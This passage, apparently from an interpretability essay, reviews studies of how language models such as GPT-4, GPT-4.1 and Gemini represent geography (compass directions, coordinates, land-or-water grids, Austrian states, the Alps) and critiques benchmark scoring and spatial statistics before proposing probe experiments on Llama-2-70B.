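In the order of the table's columns, the models were right 16%, 33% and 7% of the time on these pairs, and 86%, 86% and 89% of the time on the other seven. In the first five pairs, the incorrect part of the usual wrong answer matches the direction between the larger units. For example, Nevada is east of California, and Canada is north of the United States.

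The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Toronto is south of Portland, but the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts out about 12 degrees north of due east, so "north-east" is correct if direction means the initial heading. The shortest routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Rome to Philadelphia also start out north of due west. The models probably didn't reach their answers this way, but all the answers scored as wrong for these three pairs may describe the route correctly. Without these pairs, GPT-4 gets 58% of the misleading questions right, GPT-3.5 28% and Llama-2 13%, still far below their scores on the questions that aren't misleading.

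The misleading pairs are also closer to a compass axis, at an average of 12 degrees away compared with 19 for the others, so a smaller error in position can produce a wrong answer. On the other hand, one of the supposedly neutral pairs, Quito and New York, looks misleading, because Quito is south-west of New York even though Ecuador is south-east of most of the United States. GPT-4 got this question wrong all ten times, usually answering "south-east", while the other two models always got it right.

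*Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (Fulman et al., 2024) adds questions about distance and about which of two cities is further west. GPT-4 always answered that Pittsburgh is closer to Philadelphia than New Haven is, although New Haven is about 200 km closer. Pittsburgh and Philadelphia are both in Pennsylvania, so one would expect this error if cities in the same state seem closer together.

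State membership cannot explain another of GPT-4's errors. It always answered, wrongly, that San Diego is further west than Fresno. Both cities are in California, so a pull towards the state's centre would leave their order unchanged. Fulman and colleagues suggest that models may treat a "west coast" city as the westernmost without allowing for the curve of the coast. San Diego is on the coast, while Fresno is inland. If that is the cause, the misleading category crosses state lines, like the climate and language features that could help a probe.

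### Repeats on newer models

These results are from early models. *GPSBench* tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on the 22 questions from the second of these studies, and reports 70% accuracy on the ten about the positions of states and countries. Only five of those ten are meant to mislead, so GPT-4.1 could have scored 70% by getting the other five right and just two of the misleading ones. When the cities' coordinates were added to the questions, it got all ten right.

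GPT-4.1 can therefore compare two positions when the prompt supplies them. Its errors without coordinates could mean that it hasn't learned the positions well enough, or that it has learned them but doesn't use them. Fulman and colleagues found an example of the second problem in GPT-4, which printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction between them wrong by the benchmark's standard.

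GPT-4.1 scored zero on the questions about distance and about which city is further west, even when given coordinates. This is hard to believe, because half of these questions are easy controls, and GPT-4 had answered most of those correctly. *GPSBench* describes all 22 questions as asking for a compass direction, but the correct answer to the distance and further-west questions is the name of a city, so the scoring may be wrong.

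*GPSBench* also has a larger direction task, one of 17 tasks that together contain 57,800 questions. Each question in it names two cities on the same continent, and the model must choose whether the second is north, south, east or west of the first. The 14 models averaged 52%, about twice what guessing would give, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87%.

The 52% average is a poor measure of how well models know where cities are, because they averaged only 54% on a companion task that gives coordinates and so requires no knowledge of places. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on that task, although it calculated exact bearings correctly 99% of the time. The difficulty seems to come from offering only four options, since many true directions are diagonal. In the example that *GPSBench* gives, the expected answer is that a point in Portugal is west of a point in Kenya, but the shortest route from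 Kenya to Portugal starts closer to north than to west.

Models can get directions wrong even when a question doesn't require knowledge of real places. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models on compass directions in invented scenarios, and even the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not get every question right.

### Naming the place at a pair of coordinates

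In the reverse task in *GPSBench*, models get coordinates and have to name the city there. Even the best model named the right country far more often than the right city. We would expect this whether a model's map consists of nested categories or is continuous but imprecise.

The models' wrong answers are more informative than their scores. *GPSBench* found that models tend to replace the correct town with a larger one nearby. In one of its two examples, GPT-4.1 was given the coordinates of Villanueva, in the Colombian department of La Guajira, and answered "Maicao". Maicao is also in La Guajira, but it is about 120 km away (*GPSBench* gives 50). Valledupar, a much larger city in the neighbouring department, is about 35 km from Villanueva. The error is easier to explain if the model first chose the department and then a well-known town in it.

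In the other example, GPT-4.1 was given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, in Nigeria's Ekiti State, and answered "Akure", a prominent city about 35 km away. *GPSBench* counts the state as correct, but Akure is the capital of neighboring Ondo State. Two examples can't show which kind of error is more common. To find out, one could check the full set of answers to see whether the wrong towns are in the right province more often than other towns of similar size at the same distance from the correct town.

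*GPSBench* also moved the coordinates by random amounts of up to about a kilometre, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper interprets this as evidence of real geographic understanding rather than memorised coordinates. The test rules out a simple table that needs an exact match. But a kilometre is less than the width of most cities, so we would expect no change whether the model had nested regions or a continuous map.

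### A hundred answers about one landmark

Asking for coordinates is a different test, because a model may have seen them in its training text. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. They requested six decimal places, which corresponds to about 11 centimetres of latitude.

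GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 153 metres from north to south and 32 metres from east to west. On average, they were 214 metres too far north and 39 metres too far east. Gemini's answers varied by only 15 to 19 metres in each direction, but they averaged 316 metres too far north. Gemini was therefore more consistent but slightly less accurate, which shows that a model can give similar answers each time a question is repeated and still be wrong.

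Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks north of the column pull the answers towards them. That would be the category adjustment model applied at the scale of a few streets, with the old town as the category. But a language model could produce the same offset by recalling a neighbouring landmark's coordinates, without representing where the two are relative to each other.

A model can write a precise coordinate without a continuous quantity inside it, because the digits are nested categories. The model writes them from left to right, one or a few at a time. In the column's latitude, 47.2656° north, "47" selects a band 111 km wide, and the next two digits narrow it to about 1.1 km. Both models' average latitudes begin with 47.26 and first differ from the true value at the third decimal place, where each unit is 111 metres.

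Models cannot recall the coordinates of most places in this way. *GPSBench* gave models a place's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, their answers were within 0.1 degrees (at most about 11 km) 8% of the time, and the best model reached 12%. St. Anne's Column is likely an exception because it stands in the middle of a well-documented city.

A better test of relative position would prompt a model for the coordinates of many pairs of landmarks and, separately, for the direction between each pair. If both answers come from one map, they should agree even where the map is wrong. For example, a model that puts the column 300 metres too far north should also describe it as north of buildings that are really to its north. If the model instead recalled the coordinates and the direction independently, the errors wouldn't match.

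### Land or water

Several studies draw maps by asking a model the same question about each point of a grid. In one informal experiment, the prompt gave the latitude and longitude of a point and asked the model to answer "Land" or "Water". The points were usually two degrees apart. The shade of each point shows how the model split its probability between the two words.

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters, put land everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map had separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and larger models added Africa and South America. The best maps, from models such as GPT-4.1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had recognisable coastlines.

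In the smaller models, the continents are rough shapes with smooth, curved edges that follow neither coastlines nor national borders. A model that had memorised only the coordinates of particular cities would produce patches of land around those cities, so the smooth shapes suggest that the smaller models generalise from one location to another. The larger models follow real coasts more closely, but some of their errors are much bigger than the spacing between the points. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters made Australia far too large, a Llama 3 model drew a thin South America and patches of water inside Asia, and many models joined Madagascar to Africa.

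This smoothness is weaker evidence of how a model represents places than it looks, because much of it comes from the coordinates in the prompt. The points 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E have similar numbers, so a model that treats similar numbers alike will draw smooth edges even if it knows little about the places there. The names "Omaha" and "Council Bluffs" don't indicate that the cities are neighbours, so a probe on place names can find a continuous arrangement only if the model has learned it.

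The numbers themselves also produce patterns that have no geographical meaning. One of the Qwen maps, for example, has a cross running through the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Further training can change the map considerably. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained for programming drew a much worse map than the general version, but this doesn't show whether it had lost the geography or only the ability to answer this question.

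### Austrian states and the shape of the Alps

When a question asks for a named unit, the answer has to be a unit. Abbasi and colleagues asked language models which Austrian federal state contained each of 840 points on a grid with 10 km spacing. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. A map of GPT-4o's answers is badly distorted around Salzburg, where it identified only 47% of the points correctly.

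Abbasi and colleagues also asked for the elevation of the same points, which need not change at a state border. Both models reproduced Austria's general relief. The standard deviation of the errors was 344 metres for GPT-4o and 394 metres for Gemini. Knowing only the state would be enough to reproduce some of the relief, since Tyrol is mountainous and Burgenland is flat. They did not compare the estimates with each state's average elevation, which would be the equivalent of the country-mean baseline.

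In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on regions without official borders, such as the Alps. They divided several areas into cells 20 km across and asked the models about the centre of each cell. For the Alps, the cells covered the whole of seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy. They asked first whether each point was inside the Alps, and then how similar it was to the Alps on a scale from 0 to 1.

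All three models picked out the arc of the Alps and differed mainly at its edges. GPT-4o excluded most of the surrounding lowlands, DeepSeek's edges were more irregular and blocky, and Gemini included scattered points far from the mountains. Any two models' versions shared between 53% and 60% of their combined area. The arc crosses several national borders and leaves out most of France, so the models are not giving one answer per country. They could still be giving one answer per province, with "yes" for Tyrol and Savoy and "no" for Normandy.

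The similarity scores mostly decline gradually from the centre of the arc, as one would expect of a continuous representation. Karimi and colleagues measured how alike neighbouring cells are with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random pattern and near 1 when neighbours have almost the same score. It was between 0.87 and 0.95 for the Alps. But a map made of solid blocks can score even higher. Take a grid of 90 by 90 cells, about as many as in the Alps study, and give one half a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. Of the 16,020 pairs of adjacent cells, only 90 straddle the border, so Moran's I is

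1 − 2 × 90/16,020 ≈ 0.99

A high value therefore cannot distinguish a gradient from a few large regions.

Northern and Southern California have no official border, yet the models agreed on them more than on the Alps, with 79% to 87% of the combined area in common. GPT-4o divided the state roughly in the middle, with a transitional zone on either side. A simple rule based on the latitude in the prompt would produce similar agreement. If the state were equally wide throughout, models that divided it at 36° and 35.2° north would have 88% of the combined area in common.

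The models agreed much less elsewhere. The areas that GPT-4o and DeepSeek identified as the Sahara shared only 23% of their combined area, and Gemini's scores for Kashmir were so patchy that Moran's I fell to 0.33. GPT-4o's map of the Sahara also has a diagonal pattern that Karimi and colleagues suspect is an artefact. The pattern may have the same origin as the cross on the land-or-water map.

Karimi and colleagues did not test whether scores jump at national borders, but they published the answers for every cell. One could compare cells on the German and Austrian sides of the border at the same elevation and distance from the main ridge. A consistent jump would show that "Austria" itself raises a point's similarity to the Alps. One could also calculate how much of the variation in the scores remains after subtracting each province's average.

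### Comparing answers with a decoded map

Correct answers about direction do not require a map either. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, told 11 models two facts about three people or things, such as who is whose daughter, and asked about a relation that followed from them. They altered the models' internal states and found that the models mainly stored each stated relation as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. The facts were in the prompt and had nothing to do with geography, so the models may store facts from training differently. But a model could answer many direction questions by combining links such as "Nevada is east of California". Stevens and Coupe proposed something very similar for people.

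A probe can find position information that the model never uses, and a model can answer incorrectly even when its activations contain the right position. Researchers therefore have to test answers and probes in the same model to learn whether the errors in its answers come from its map.

Llama-2-70B would be a good choice, because Gurnee and Tegmark's most accurate map of the United States came from it and Fulman and colleagues asked a model of the same family and size about Reno. They probably used the version trained for conversation, which would need its own probe. San Diego and Reno are too close together for the probe to order reliably. They are about 240 km apart from east to west, while the probe's typical error in that direction is about 460 km. If the errors for the two cities are independent and normally distributed, the probe would put them in the right order only 64% of the time,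 even if states had no effect.

Several hundred pairs would be enough. Half should be like San Diego and Reno, whose order is the reverse of their states' order, and the other half should be equally far apart but in the same order as their states. If the probe gets many more of the first half wrong, the positions it reads from the activations are already biased towards those of the states. Refitting the probe after subtracting each state's average would show whether the activations also encode the cities' own positions. If the probe does equally well on both halves but the model's answers do not, the model encodes the positions but the information is lost before it answers.
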